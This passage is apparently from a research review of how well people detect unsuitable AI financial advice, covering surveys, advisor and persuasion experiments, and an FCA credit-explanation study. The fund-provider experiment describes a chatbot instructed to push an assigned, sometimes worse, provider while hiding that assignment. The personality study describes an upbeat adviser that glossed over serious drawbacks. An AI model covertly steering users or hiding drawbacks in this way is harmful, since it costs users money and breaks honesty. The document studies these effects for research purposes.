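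Some of the ten interviewees had only watched a demonstration, and the paper doesn't report how many. They could judge whether the screens looked clear but could say little about whether the system interpreted their goals correctly, because they hadn't given it any goals to work from.

Yang and colleagues asked five language models whether the interview text expressed a positive or negative emotion. They calculated a score from the probabilities of each model's most likely next words, then averaged the scores to reduce the effect of any one model's bias. The results were mostly positive. However, all five models are based on Qwen, so they may well share biases that averaging cannot remove. The score also doesn't measure whether a plan suited the client, since a client who was delighted with an unsuitable plan would raise it.

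Complaints are more informative than mood, but their number depends on both how many plans are mismatched and how many of the mismatches users notice. Suppose one system gives 20 of its 100 users a plan that doesn't match their intent, and they notice 10% of the mismatches. Another gives 4 users a mismatched plan, and they notice half. If everyone who notices complains, each system receives two complaints, although the first has five times as many mismatches. Interviewers could tell the systems apart only if they knew which plans were mismatched.

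The complaints about speed and data leaks are still worth acting on. Users can observe delays directly, and their worry about privacy is real whether or not the data are safe. Their judgements of the advice itself are less dependable. In experiments on investment advice, users' ratings did not reflect real differences in quality, and in credit decisions, confidence did not match accuracy.

### Why diverse ideas can all be unsuitable

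The 178.4% gain reported in the paper comes from an experiment without human participants. Yang and colleagues tested whether language models produced a greater variety of ideas when they used "brainwriting", in which participants first write down ideas independently and then share and develop them. Models generated 30 discussion topics in each of three fields (mathematical sciences, finance and philosophy). Other runs then produced ideas about these topics, some of them using brainwriting.

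They converted each text into a list of 3,584 numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A method called k-means clustering then sorted the texts into k groups of similar ones. The team tried values of k from 3 to 12 and kept the five groupings whose clusters were most clearly separated. Finally, they calculated the entropy of each set of texts:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of a set's texts in a given cluster. Entropy is zero when all the texts are in one cluster, and it rises as they spread more evenly over more clusters. With base-2 logarithms, 20 ideas split 16 to 4 between two clusters have an entropy of 0.72. The same number split evenly among four clusters have an entropy of 2, which is 177% higher. The published gain from brainwriting with background information, compared with models generating opinions independently, is about this size.

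The formula doesn't account for what a client wants. If agents suggested gold, technology shares, commercial property and a cryptocurrency for the retiree's savings, the four ideas might fall into four clusters and earn the maximum score, even though any of them could breach her limit. Four variations on a three-year savings account would probably share one cluster and score zero, although all of them would protect her capital.

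Variety may still help a reviewer. A wider range of proposals is more likely to include a suitable one, and an expert who argues against shares might prompt the retiree to mention her limit again. But somebody has to recognise and choose the suitable proposal, and the experiment didn't test that step.

### How much consumers would delegate

Surveys reach many more people than usability studies, though most of their respondents have never used a financial agent. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, commissioned *AI Consumer Research* as evidence for a review of AI in retail finance. For this survey, the polling company Yonder questioned 5,026 UK adults with everyday bank accounts in April 2026, using quotas to make the sample representative.

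Each respondent read about three versions of an imaginary AI service in one of five areas of personal finance, in order of increasing autonomy. In the first, the AI makes suggestions but "you make the decision and take any action yourself". In the second, it can also act, but only with the person's permission each time. In the third, it follows instructions or goals set in advance, acts without asking each time, and notifies the person of what it has done. The table gives the share who said they would "definitely" or "probably" use each version if it were available now.

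| Area | Suggests only | Acts with permission | Acts on preset instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Switching products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| All areas | 36% | 30% | 20% |

Willingness to use the AI falls more when it stops asking permission to act than when it goes from making suggestions to acting with permission. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so some of the fall may come from comparing each version with the less autonomous one before it. 52% would not use even the version that only makes suggestions, so a right of approval won't persuade everyone. People who had used AI before were more willing to use every version, at 48% for suggestions only, 40% for acting with permission and 28% for acting without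 it.

These answers are about a service that works as described. The saving and investing version considers the person's plans and "how comfortable you are with risk", then suggests options that may suit them. Respondents could say whether they wanted such a service, but they had no recommendation to judge. The descriptions also mention only "an AI", not several agents passing work to one another. The phrase "how comfortable you are with risk" is also the kind of wording in which the retiree's 10% was lost.

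Respondents trusted AI tools much more to explain things clearly (57%) than to avoid giving misleading information (16%) or to admit when they didn't know something (20%). The retiree's memo is an example of a clear explanation that misleads.

### Whether people check

Most people who had used AI while choosing a financial product said they checked its advice. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% said they had compared it with information from a provider or another source, and 14% to 25% said they had followed the AI's suggestion. Respondents could give more than one answer, so some of those who followed the advice had presumably checked it first.

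The kind of check matters more than one would think from these percentages. Comparing a memo with a provider's website can reveal a wrong fee or an outdated interest rate. But in the retiree's case, it would only confirm the memo's figures, and she might become more confident in the wrong plan.

The FCA's research also suggests that the people most willing to give up control may be the least inclined to check. Yonder compared regular AI users who trusted AI to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them with regular users who didn't. In the trusting group, 51% said they were likely to use an autonomous service, compared with 21% of the sceptics. The trusting users were also more likely to believe they could complain through a formal route if AI advice went wrong (39% against 18%). No such route exists for investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot. A survey can't establish whether trust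 leads to delegation or the other way round, but a firm that lets customers choose their level of oversight should expect the trusting ones to choose less.

The survey's list of 12 possible harms also left out the risk that the AI might misunderstand what respondents wanted, so the results don't show whether they had thought of it. The list did include mistakes that would cost them money, which highly concerned 62% of respondents, and recommendations that benefited companies instead of them, which worried 63%.

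### How much human review they want

Demand for a human reviewer depends heavily on how the pollster asks. When Yonder asked what would make people more likely to use AI for their money, 22% put being able to opt out or speak to a human among their top three answers. Clear rules protecting them if something went wrong came first at 32%, followed by a proven record of accuracy at 30%.

An American survey produced a much higher figure. *Most Americans are OK with AI managing their money* (Randall, 2026) reports on a September 2026 poll of 2,000 US adults by FIS, which sells technology to banks, and the research firm Kantar. When asked for their top three conditions for trusting an AI assistant with their money, 56% chose access to a human who could review and override its decisions, and 58% chose a refund guarantee for mistakes. The two surveys were run in different countries and used different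 questions. FIS asked about conditions for trust, whereas Yonder asked what would change people's behaviour, and a quarter of Yonder's respondents said that nothing on the list would.

Users' comfort also depends on the task. In the FIS survey, 57% were comfortable with an AI flagging or freezing a suspicious payment without asking first, but only 40% with it applying for a loan or credit card. Freezing a payment is usually easy to reverse and serves a goal that almost every customer shares, while choosing a loan requires the AI to know much more about the person. Older people were especially reluctant. 11% of those aged 62 to 69, and 3% of those aged 70 or over, said they were ready to hand day-to-day money management to an AI assistant, compared with 61% of people aged 30 to 45.

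Affluent investors also seem to want a person involved. *AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust* (Diamant, 2026) reports an HSBC survey in which 57% of affluent US investors used AI for financial tasks, but only 7% called it the greatest influence on their latest investment decision. The ideal for 38% was to use AI for ideas or analysis and have an adviser validate the results. HSBC sells financial advice, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. In the same survey, 44% said AI made them more willing to take calculated risks. That could be a problem for an investor with a firm loss limit, and feeling more confident would not help her notice it.

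### Finance staff

Professionals say they strongly support human oversight. Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic AI is handling more finance work* describes a survey, conducted for the technology company Maximor, of 100 chief financial officers (CFOs) at firms with annual revenue between $50 million and $500 million. Two-thirds called human oversight of AI agents in finance "extremely" or "very" critical to ensuring accuracy, and another 30% called it somewhat critical. Almost four in five said agents handled at least a quarter of their accounting and finance workload.

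In the same survey, 86% said their finance team had encountered inaccurate or invented data while using AI, yet 55% mostly or completely trusted AI to deliver accurate data. That trust can be reasonable despite the errors if they were rare or easy to fix. Many teams therefore catch some errors, but we can't tell from the 86% what share they catch. The remaining teams may have better tools or check less. The questions were also about accuracy, not whether a recommendation serves its purpose.

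*Finanzinstitute setzen bei Agentic AI auf menschliche Kontrolle* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026) reports on a Handelsblatt Research Institute study of 159 decision-makers in finance and insurance. SPS, a Swiss technology company, paid for the study. The most common use of AI agents was advising retail customers, at 37.7%. Experts interviewed for the study thought agents could prepare checks and spot anomalies, but wanted qualified staff to make the final assessment in complex cases.

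The study also found that 68% thought specialist outsourcing partners could help banks and insurers introduce agents faster and more safely, a result that suits the study's sponsor, which is in the technology business. One interviewee, Nils Abels, a board member of the bank Hamburger Volksbank, said the greatest risk was trusting the technology too quickly, because after several good experiences staff easily come to believe that its results are generally right. In signal detection theory, this means their threshold for objecting rises. The change would be hard to detect with an opinion survey, since staff who check less also find fewer errors to report.

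## Experiments on investment advice that does not fit the client

Researchers need to know what advice would suit people to test whether they notice unsuitable advice. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, avoided this problem by giving participants an invented investor's goals to pursue. Later experiments used stronger models and real payments. One randomly gave people sound or unsound advice, so researchers can use its results to calculate a detection rate.

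### Borrowed goals and four stocks

Takayanagi and colleagues recruited 64 people through a university and analysed the results of 60. Participants played one of three investors. One liked fast-growing healthcare companies, one wanted steady dividends from established companies, and one took risks on undervalued companies in industries that rise and fall with the economy. Each investor had three preferences, which participants had to work out from a story of 150 to 200 words. Real clients can be in a similar position, since they may know their circumstances but not the financial terms for them.

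The session then had four steps:

1. The participant talked to an AI adviser, which asked questions until it had covered the preferences it was looking for. This usually took about five minutes.
2. A language model summarized the participant's answers as an investor profile.
3. The participant discussed four stocks with the adviser, in a separate conversation for each. The adviser had recent share prices, a description of the company and the transcript of a call with its investors. A personalized version also had the profile.
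4. The participant ranked the four stocks by how much they wanted to invest in each, and rated the adviser on seven-point scales.

Each participant went through these steps with two versions of the adviser. One group of 29 people compared a personalized adviser with an unpersonalized one, and another group of 31 compared two personalized advisers with different personalities.

A financial expert had scored each stock from 0 to 3, giving one point for each of the investor's preferences it met. The ranking by score served as the correct answer, so the experiment measured how well people's choices fitted a client's goals.

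### How well the adviser learned the goals

Elicitation accuracy is the average share of an investor's preferences that the adviser's profile captured:

accuracy = (1/n) × Σ (preferences captured / preferences the investor has)

Here n is the number of conversations. If three conversations capture three, two and one of the three preferences, the accuracy is (1 + 0.67 + 0.33) / 3, or 67%.

The AI advisers averaged 70%, compared with 85% for a human financial expert who held similar interviews. They matched the expert on the growth investor (78% each) and came close on the income investor (82% against 89%). On the risk-taking investor they scored 53%, against the expert's 89%, and Takayanagi and colleagues put the score from guessing at 50%. The expert interviewed three people per investor, so the expert's score for each investor is based on just nine preferences (89% is eight out of nine).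 Even so, the expert would have had to make three more mistakes on the risk-taking investor to fall to 56%, close to the AI advisers' score.

### How a wrong profile spreads

To compare each participant's ranking with the expert's, the researchers used Spearman's rho. If d is the difference between a stock's positions in the two rankings, n is the number of stocks and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

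For four stocks, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/10. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0. A participant who puts the most suitable stock third but keeps the others in the right order has Σd² = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which gives a rho of 0.4.

The table shows the average rho for each adviser. A profile counts as right if it captured at least two of the three preferences.

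| Adviser | All participants | Profile right | Profile wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalized | 0.11 | n/a | n/a |
| Personalized | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Personalized, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalized, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

When the profile was wrong, people who used the basic personalized adviser ranked the stocks worse than chance. One possible cause is a confusion that Takayanagi and colleagues observed between growth stocks, whose companies investors expect to expand quickly, and value stocks, which look cheap for what the company earns or owns. Suppose a participant playing the risk-taking investor asks for growth when the story describes value. The profile records "growth", and the adviser recommends growth stocks and criticizes value stocks in all four conversations. The participant can't discover the mistake by comparing the conversations,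 because they all agree. The retiree has the same difficulty with her memo, in which every later stage is consistent with "moderate".

The experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues doesn't establish their plausible conclusion that an adviser with a wrong profile steers people towards the wrong investments. The averages in the table imply that only about seven of the 29 people had a wrong profile with the basic personalized adviser, and the researchers didn't decide at random who got one. Somebody who misunderstood the story could easily have misinformed the adviser and also ranked the stocks badly regardless of its advice. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give some participants an accurate profile and others a deliberately corrupted one. The case for personalization is also weaker than it looks, since the improvement over the unpersonalized adviser was statistically significant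 only among people whose profiles were right.

The setting differs from the retiree's in other ways. The adviser ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a better one would probably make fewer mistakes in the interview. Participants dealt with one adviser, not a team of agents, although passing a summary from the interview to the discussion was much like a handoff between agents. Their goals were also ones they had only just read about. A woman who knows that she can't afford to lose £20,000 may notice a bad recommendation that a student playing her would miss.

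### When the client is the source of the error

In the retiree's workflow, a reviewer could find the lost limit by going back to her original instruction, but this fails if the client's own statement was wrong. Besides mixing up growth and value, some participants contradicted themselves. For example, some were interested in companies that sell non-essential consumer goods but asked for stocks that don't depend on the state of the economy, even though demand for such goods does. The model was also more likely to invent preferences when answers were uncertain or contradictory.

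Real investors' answers are also unstable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used an American survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. There were four possible answers, and 41% of households chose a different one the second time. The financial crisis happened between the interviews, so some probably had good reason to change their minds. But in a separate study with no crisis, 36% of people changed their answers by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10 within six months.

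Bakshi and colleagues then described 800 of the American households to seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, changing only the answer about risk. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. On the retiree's £200,000, that would be £48,000 to £70,000. The swings are this large because the models weigh stated risk tolerance heavily, as Ross and Lo also found in *One Size Fits None* (2026). On both occasions, a reviewer who compared the recommendation with the client's latest answer would find that they matched.

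In a scripted test, asking one clarifying question removed most of the problem. When the simulated client corrected the earlier answer, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded to changes that the client confirmed. Such a question could help the retiree, who could explain what she meant by 10%. It would help less with someone who confuses growth and value, because they might confirm the mistake.

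Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, in *AI Financial Advice* (2026), found that advice depends on what users ask as well as on the model, and they expect this to limit its quality even as models improve. Blumberg (2026), summarizing that research in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, reports that prompts written by people with lower financial literacy led to recommendations that would build less wealth. These people would probably also have the most trouble noticing what they had left out of their prompts.

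### Ratings and the adviser's personality

Participants in the 2024 experiment gave the unpersonalized adviser 5.76 out of 7 for understanding their needs, and the personalized one 5.72. The unpersonalized adviser had no profile of them when it discussed the stocks, but it had interviewed them beforehand, so some may have been rating the interview. Only the rating for providing the necessary financial knowledge clearly differed, with 5.97 for the personalized adviser and 5.52 for the other. With 29 people, the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences.

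The comparison of personalities is more worrying. The researchers instructed one adviser to be extroverted, agreeable and open but low in conscientiousness and neuroticism, and gave the other the opposite traits. People who used the extroverted adviser ranked the stocks less well (0.12 against 0.26), though the researchers don't report that this difference was statistically significant. They were still significantly more willing to use it again (5.46 out of 7 against 4.88). Among people whom both advisers had profiled correctly, the extroverted one also scored higher on emotional trust, meaning how content they felt to rely on it (5.24 against 4.71).

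The advisers' choice of words may explain this. In a count based on a financial dictionary, the extroverted adviser used more positive words, and the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. The researchers also read the conversations and found that the extroverted adviser dwelt on an investment's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks. Some participants described it as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident. A firm that used customer feedback to choose between them would probably pick the extroverted one.

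The two advisers differed in what they told people as well as in how they sounded, so the experiment can't show how much tone alone contributes to trust.

### The same recommendation in three styles

In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) kept the recommendation constant and varied its presentation. They wrote eight situations about topics such as credit card debt, emergency savings and long-term investing. ChatGPT drafted advice for each in a neutral, analytical style, and the researchers checked it. They then rewrote it by hand twice, once in the measured style of a certified financial planner and once in the chatty style of an online community. The facts, figures and main reasoning stayed the same, although independent readers noticed potentially important additions in five of the eight sets, mostly anecdotes in the community version.

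The researchers also varied the source label. Some participants saw the correct label, some a wrong one and some none. The 285 American adults each rated four pieces of advice, for 1,140 ratings in all. To measure trust, the researchers asked whether participants would trust the advice if they were the person described. To measure intended reliance, they asked whether participants would feel comfortable following it.

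Style and labels affected different judgements. Compared with the AI style, the planner's style raised people's opinion of the message (its readability, reasoning and relevance) by 0.33 standard deviations. Their concern that the advice was misleading or could cause financial harm was 0.25 standard deviations lower. An "expert" label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable, by 0.23 standard deviations compared with no label. The researchers found no sign that the label worked better when the style matched it. When participants saw all three versions side by side, 47% ranked the planner's first and 24% the AI's. Only 7% said the displayed source had influenced them.

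Trust correlated most strongly with people's ratings of the advice's overall quality, and intended reliance correlated most strongly with trust. A statistical model that used only the style, label and situation, including how familiar the situation was, explained 15% of the variation in intended reliance. Adding people's other ratings raised this to 83%. But people gave all the ratings on the same form, and anyone with a good general impression of the advice would tend to score it highly throughout, which makes the 83% less impressive. Kapadia and colleagues therefore treat the links as associations, not causes. Their related paper, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), also has 285 participants and the same design, so it probably doesn't count as independent support.

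The experiment can't measure how well people detect faulty advice, because all the advice was meant to be sound. A careful reader and a gullible one could therefore give the same ratings. For example, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rated the message more favourably, but that may have been the right response to good advice.

How much people say they would rely on advice may also be a poor guide to what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or without any discussion. Participants rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. Although donating to charity differs from investing, the result is a reason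 to look for experiments that record financial choices.

### Sound and unsound advice about two funds

The closest test of detection comes from Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Their online experiment, run in April and May 2026, had 3,700 participants, of whom 2,300 acted as investors and the rest as advisers or as a bank. Each investor decided how much of a 100-unit income to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose between two providers. Provider A took 2 units from every contribution and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units from every contribution and 3% of the final value. Both funds followed the same index, so for a contribution of x the better provider was the one with the larger value of

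(x − commission) × (1 − final fee)

For a contribution of 45, this gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 for A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 for B. For a contribution of 100, it gives 89.2 for A and 91.2 for B. A is better up to 66 units and B is better from 67, regardless of how the index performs or how the investor feels about risk, so nobody had to guess at an unstated preference. Every investor had the information needed to check the advice, although using it took some arithmetic.

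Some investors received no advice, and others chatted with an adviser that promoted a randomly chosen provider. In two conditions, the adviser was a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, that was instructed to always promote its assigned provider and never reveal the assignment. When asked neutrally, the same model identified the better provider 99% of the time, so the bad advice came from its instructions, not from an inability to do the calculations.

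The published results are the shares of investors who chose the better provider. If choosing the other provider counts as rejecting the advice, these shares convert into detection and false-alarm rates. For investors without advice, the table shows what the rates would be if someone had secretly picked a provider for them. The last column gives the resulting sensitivity, d′.

| Adviser | Unsound advice rejected | Sound advice rejected | d′ |
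|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0.7 |
| Neutral chatbot | 34% | 13% | 0.7 |
| Bank's chatbot | 35% | 10% | 0.9 |
| Lay person | 49% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Professional adviser | 38% | 18% | 0.6 |

About two-thirds of people followed the chatbot when it promoted the worse provider. Yet the values of d′ are so close that chance could explain the differences. If so, talking to a chatbot left people about as able to tell the two providers apart as they were without advice, but much less willing to go against the recommendation. People rejected more of the bad advice from lay advisers than from the chatbot, but they also rejected more of the good advice, so they weren't clearly better at recognizing bad advice when it came from a human.

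Following the chatbot was sensible if most of its advice was good. Suppose it advised 100 people and was wrong for 10 of them, the same rate as in the earlier example of 100 memos. If people rejected advice at the rates found for the neutral chatbot, about 3 of those 10 would reject the bad advice, but about 12 of the other 90 would reject good advice. Overall, 82% would end up with the better provider, compared with 64% without any advice and 90% if everyone had followed the advice. People would do better on their own only if the chatbot were wrong for more than about 45% of them.

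Someone in the retiree's position might detect the problem more often than the investors in the experiment did. Under the experiment's payment rules, choosing the worse provider cost an investor about 9p on average at most, so investors had little reason to calculate which was better. The most common number of messages sent to the adviser was one. The chatbot was also arguing for a particular answer, whereas an agent that received "moderate" at a handoff would not be steering her towards one and might reveal the problem if she asked the right question. In other ways, the investors had an easier task. They had both providers' fees and a simple goal, which is more help than the retiree's memo gives her, and they were judging one adviser's recommendation, with no chain of agents behind it.

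### Whether knowledge or a warning helped

Financial knowledge protected the investors a little. When either chatbot promoted the worse provider, the share who resisted rose by about 5 percentage points with each additional correct answer on a four-question financial literacy test. The average score was 3.5 out of 4, so the test could hardly distinguish an informed amateur from an expert.

University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), a press release about the experiment, goes further, suggesting that AI can persuade financially capable people to abandon choices they would otherwise have made correctly. The evidence is that people who invested larger amounts tended to be more financially literate and chose the better provider 88% of the time without advice, but only about 48% of the time when a chatbot promoted the worse one. However, Greubel and colleagues point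 out that many people may just choose the lower percentage fee, which is the right choice for large contributions and the wrong one for small ones. This would also explain why people who invested smaller amounts chose correctly only 28% of the time without advice, well below the 50% expected from guessing. So when the chatbot changed the choices of people investing larger amounts, it may in some cases have overridden this rule rather than sound judgement.

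Disclosing a conflict of interest made no measurable difference to how often investors rejected unsound advice. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. They rejected 35% of the unsound advice, compared with 34% among those who used the neutral chatbot. But the disclosure didn't identify which provider would earn the bank its bonus, so investors had a reason to be suspicious but weren't told what to check. The experiment didn't test a warning that named the favoured provider or showed the total cost of each, which might have worked better.

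Investors rated the sound advice more highly. Average satisfaction with the neutral chatbot was 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Ratings can therefore partly reflect the quality of advice, and the 2024 study may have missed a similar difference because its groups were small. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt a firm to audit its advice. This might work across thousands of conversations, but it would do little for an individual client, because people who received bad advice were still fairly satisfied on average.

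### Following advice part of the way

An investor choosing between two providers has to accept or reject the recommendation, but most investment decisions allow a compromise. Researchers measure compromises with the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

*GPT has become financially literate* (Niszczota and Abbas, 2023) reports an early experiment with GPT-3.5 in which people estimated how much someone should save each month to reach a goal, saw the model's answer and could then revise their own. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average weight they gave the advice was 0.65. People who considered themselves less knowledgeable about finance gave it more weight than those who considered themselves more knowledgeable (0.74 compared with 0.59), but their actual knowledge made no detectable difference.

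Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, found a similar pattern with whole portfolios. In spring 2024, 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They were then randomly shown either a risky portfolio recommended by GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one recommended by GPT-4o, and could revise their choices. Neither recommendation took the person's circumstances into account.

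About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in people's final portfolios. Of the participants, 81% made changes, typically moving about halfway towards the advice. People who saw the risky portfolio took more risk and had a higher expected return, but their return relative to risk did not detectably improve. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference to how far people followed it. The experiment didn't measure what each person wanted, so it can't show how many of these changes were mistakes. But it shows that a recommendation unrelated to a person's goals can substantially change how much risk they take.

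Moving only halfway towards the advice does little to protect someone with a firm limit. Suppose the retiree had first decided to put 20% of her savings into shares, the most her limit allows, and then read the memo recommending 50%. If she compromised at 35%, she would hold £70,000 in shares and £130,000 in bonds. In the same bad year, with shares down 30% and bonds down 5%, she would lose £27,500, which is £7,500 more than she can accept.

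## Experiments on finding errors in credit decisions

In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment for the FCA in which 8,860 UK adults chose whether to accept or challenge a decision to refuse credit. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so they could measure how often people caught each kind. People caught an error they could check far more often than errors that took judgement, and fuller explanations made the errors that took judgement harder to catch.

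### Five applications and four explanations

Participants imagined that they had applied for a credit card. For each of five applications, they read a profile, which they were told to treat as true, and a letter from the lender with the result and an explanation. They knew that an algorithm had helped with the decision and could make mistakes. They could accept the decision, challenge it or answer "I don't know", and they earned money for every correct answer. They saw one correct approval, one correct rejection and three wrongful rejections in random order.

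The algorithm was a decision tree, which is much simpler than an LLM. It sorted applicants with a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone had opened a debt collection account against them in the past two years. Belton and colleagues built it from real credit files to predict whether a person would miss a payment in the next 12 months.

Each participant received one of four kinds of explanation, chosen at random:

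- **Data list:** all six pieces of information available to the algorithm, with their sources and the average for past applicants, but no indication of which ones the algorithm had used.
- **Factors:** only the information the algorithm had used, with its importance and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval.
- **Factors and context:** the same factors, with their sources and averages.
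- **Factors, context and rule:** all of the above, plus the exact rule that produced the decision.

### One error of each type

The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the letters. In the case with wrong input data, the applicant earned £40,000 and had never had a debt collection account, but the lender's letter listed one. The algorithm rejected anyone who had such an account. Participants could find the error by comparing the 0 in the applicant's profile with the 1 in the letter.

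In the second case, the debt collection account was real, but the applicant earned £180,000, had no late payments and was using only 11% of their credit limit. The algorithm applied the same rule and used no other information. The letter matched the profile, so participants had to judge whether one old debt should outweigh everything in the applicant's favour.

The third applicant had made one late payment, had paid off 2% of their credit and was using 80% of a £2,000 limit. The algorithm rejected people with that combination. This applicant's income was £280,000, so the £1,600 debt was about two days' income. The algorithm had the income figure but did not use it.

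The table shows the share of participants who judged each decision correctly, adjusted for small differences in age and sex between the groups.

| Decision | Data list | Factors | Factors and context | Factors, context and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Overreliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant factor ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
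| Correct rejection | 94% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 96% |

People detected the two judgement errors less often with the fullest explanation than with the data list, by 18 and 20 percentage points. Of 30 wrongly rejected applicants, ten with each of the three errors, about 22 would challenge the decision after reading the data list and about 18 after reading the fullest explanation.

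If the fuller explanations had only made people reluctant to object, people should also have accepted the correct rejection more often, but they didn't. This suggests people became worse at telling good decisions from bad ones. The evidence is weak, though, because there was only one correct rejection and it was an easy case. The applicant had four debt collection accounts, earned £21,117 and was using 96% of their credit limit.

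### Two hypotheses, and a third

Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons, which they call speculative. The first is that simple errors are harder to spot among more information. In the case with wrong input data, the data list had six rows and the other explanations had only one, so the mistaken 1 was easier to see in those. Detection was 2 points higher with two of the three shorter tables.

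Their second hypothesis is that a stated rule leads people to check whether the lender followed it instead of whether it was sound. The applicant with the £180,000 income had a debt collection account, and the rule was to reject anyone with one. A participant who checked the application against the rule would find nothing wrong.

Comparing the last two columns gives the cleanest evidence because those groups' letters differed only in the rule. Adding the rule lowered detection by 12 points for overreliance on one factor and by 5 points for the ignored factor. This fits the second hypothesis well, but the rule also gave people more to read and slightly lowered detection of the wrong input data. To separate the hypotheses, researchers could add a passage of the same length that didn't describe the algorithm's logic.

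The data list may also have done so well mainly because it displayed one telling comparison, like the one missing from the retiree's memo. It put the applicant's income of £180,000 or £280,000 beside the average of £43,166. The other letters left income out because the algorithm hadn't used it, so participants had to look back at the profile to notice it. The income comparison can't explain why adding the rule did harm, because neither the group shown the rule nor the one it was compared with saw income in the letter.

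### More confident, less accurate

People given the fuller explanations felt better informed. Of those given the data list, 62% agreed that they had enough information and 72% felt confident about challenging a decision. In the other groups, the first figure was 12 to 16 points higher and the second was 4 to 6 points higher. People in those groups were also better at identifying which factor mattered most to the algorithm (83% to 85%, against 67% with the data list), but they caught fewer of its errors.

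The confidence question was how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". Someone who rarely thinks a lender is wrong, but would happily argue when they do, could truthfully answer "very confident", so the answers don't show that people overestimated their own accuracy. However, based on these answers, a lender who chose among the explanations by asking customers how they felt would reject the most effective one.

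Participants who challenged a decision had to choose a reason from a list, and in the story the lender promised to reconsider only if the reason was valid. When the error was wrong input data, 69% of those who challenged the decision after reading the data list chose the right reason. So about 63% of everyone who read the data list both noticed and located this error, compared with about 73% of those who read the fullest explanation. For the ignored factor, more participants did both with the data list (about 31%) than with the fullest explanation (14%).

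Among participants who challenged the overreliance error after reading the data list, only 19% named it correctly, but this understates what people understood. Across the groups, 79% chose another true answer, that the algorithm had ignored something important. The FCA attributes the poor result to the similarity of the two answers.

### From credit letters to agent workflows

Each of these errors could also occur in the retiree's workflow. An agent might copy her 10% loss limit as 20%, which a reviewer could check against her original instruction. The portfolio agent might rely too heavily on one factor by choosing funds from the word "moderate" alone, or it might have her three-year time horizon on file and never use it. If the trace gave the rule as "moderate risk: half shares, half bonds", which leaves out her time horizon, a reviewer could still confirm that the agent had followed the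 rule and approve the memo.

We can only infer that people would miss these mismatches at similar rates, or even in the same order, because nobody in the FCA experiment saw a language model or a chain of agents, or judged whether a recommendation suited a client's goals. Each error type also appeared in only one application, so the gap between 77% and 51% may partly reflect the particular applicants. Belton and colleagues counted a decision as correct if it matched their own prediction of a missed payment, but a participant could reasonably think that somebody who had paid late and paid off only 2% of their credit was a poor risk at any income.

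Participants in the experiment probably found errors more easily than the retiree would. They always had the true profile in front of them, while her memo omits her limit. Three of the five decisions were wrong, a far higher share than a reviewer would normally see. All three errors were rejections, which an applicant has an obvious reason to question, whereas her memo offers the monthly income she asked for. Finally, a decision tree's rule describes exactly how it reached its answer, but an agent's stated reasons may not, so checking whether the agent followed them may not test how it actually decided.

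However, unlike the FCA's participants, the retiree could question the agents and would be judging her own case.

### Bankers who overrode good advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The study came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The 705 bankers chose between real borrowers, though in an artificial setting. The researchers had recruited 528 members of the public and lent each 100 units of experimental money, which an imaginary project turned into 300. The borrowers then chose how much to repay. Each banker later saw 12 pairs of borrowers, described by age, gender, nationality, education, income and score on an interview questionnaire, and chose one from each pair to lend to. The banker's pay depended on what one of the chosen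 borrowers had repaid.

Some bankers decided alone, while others also saw grades from one of two AI models that predicted repayment. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and the "fair" one did not. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

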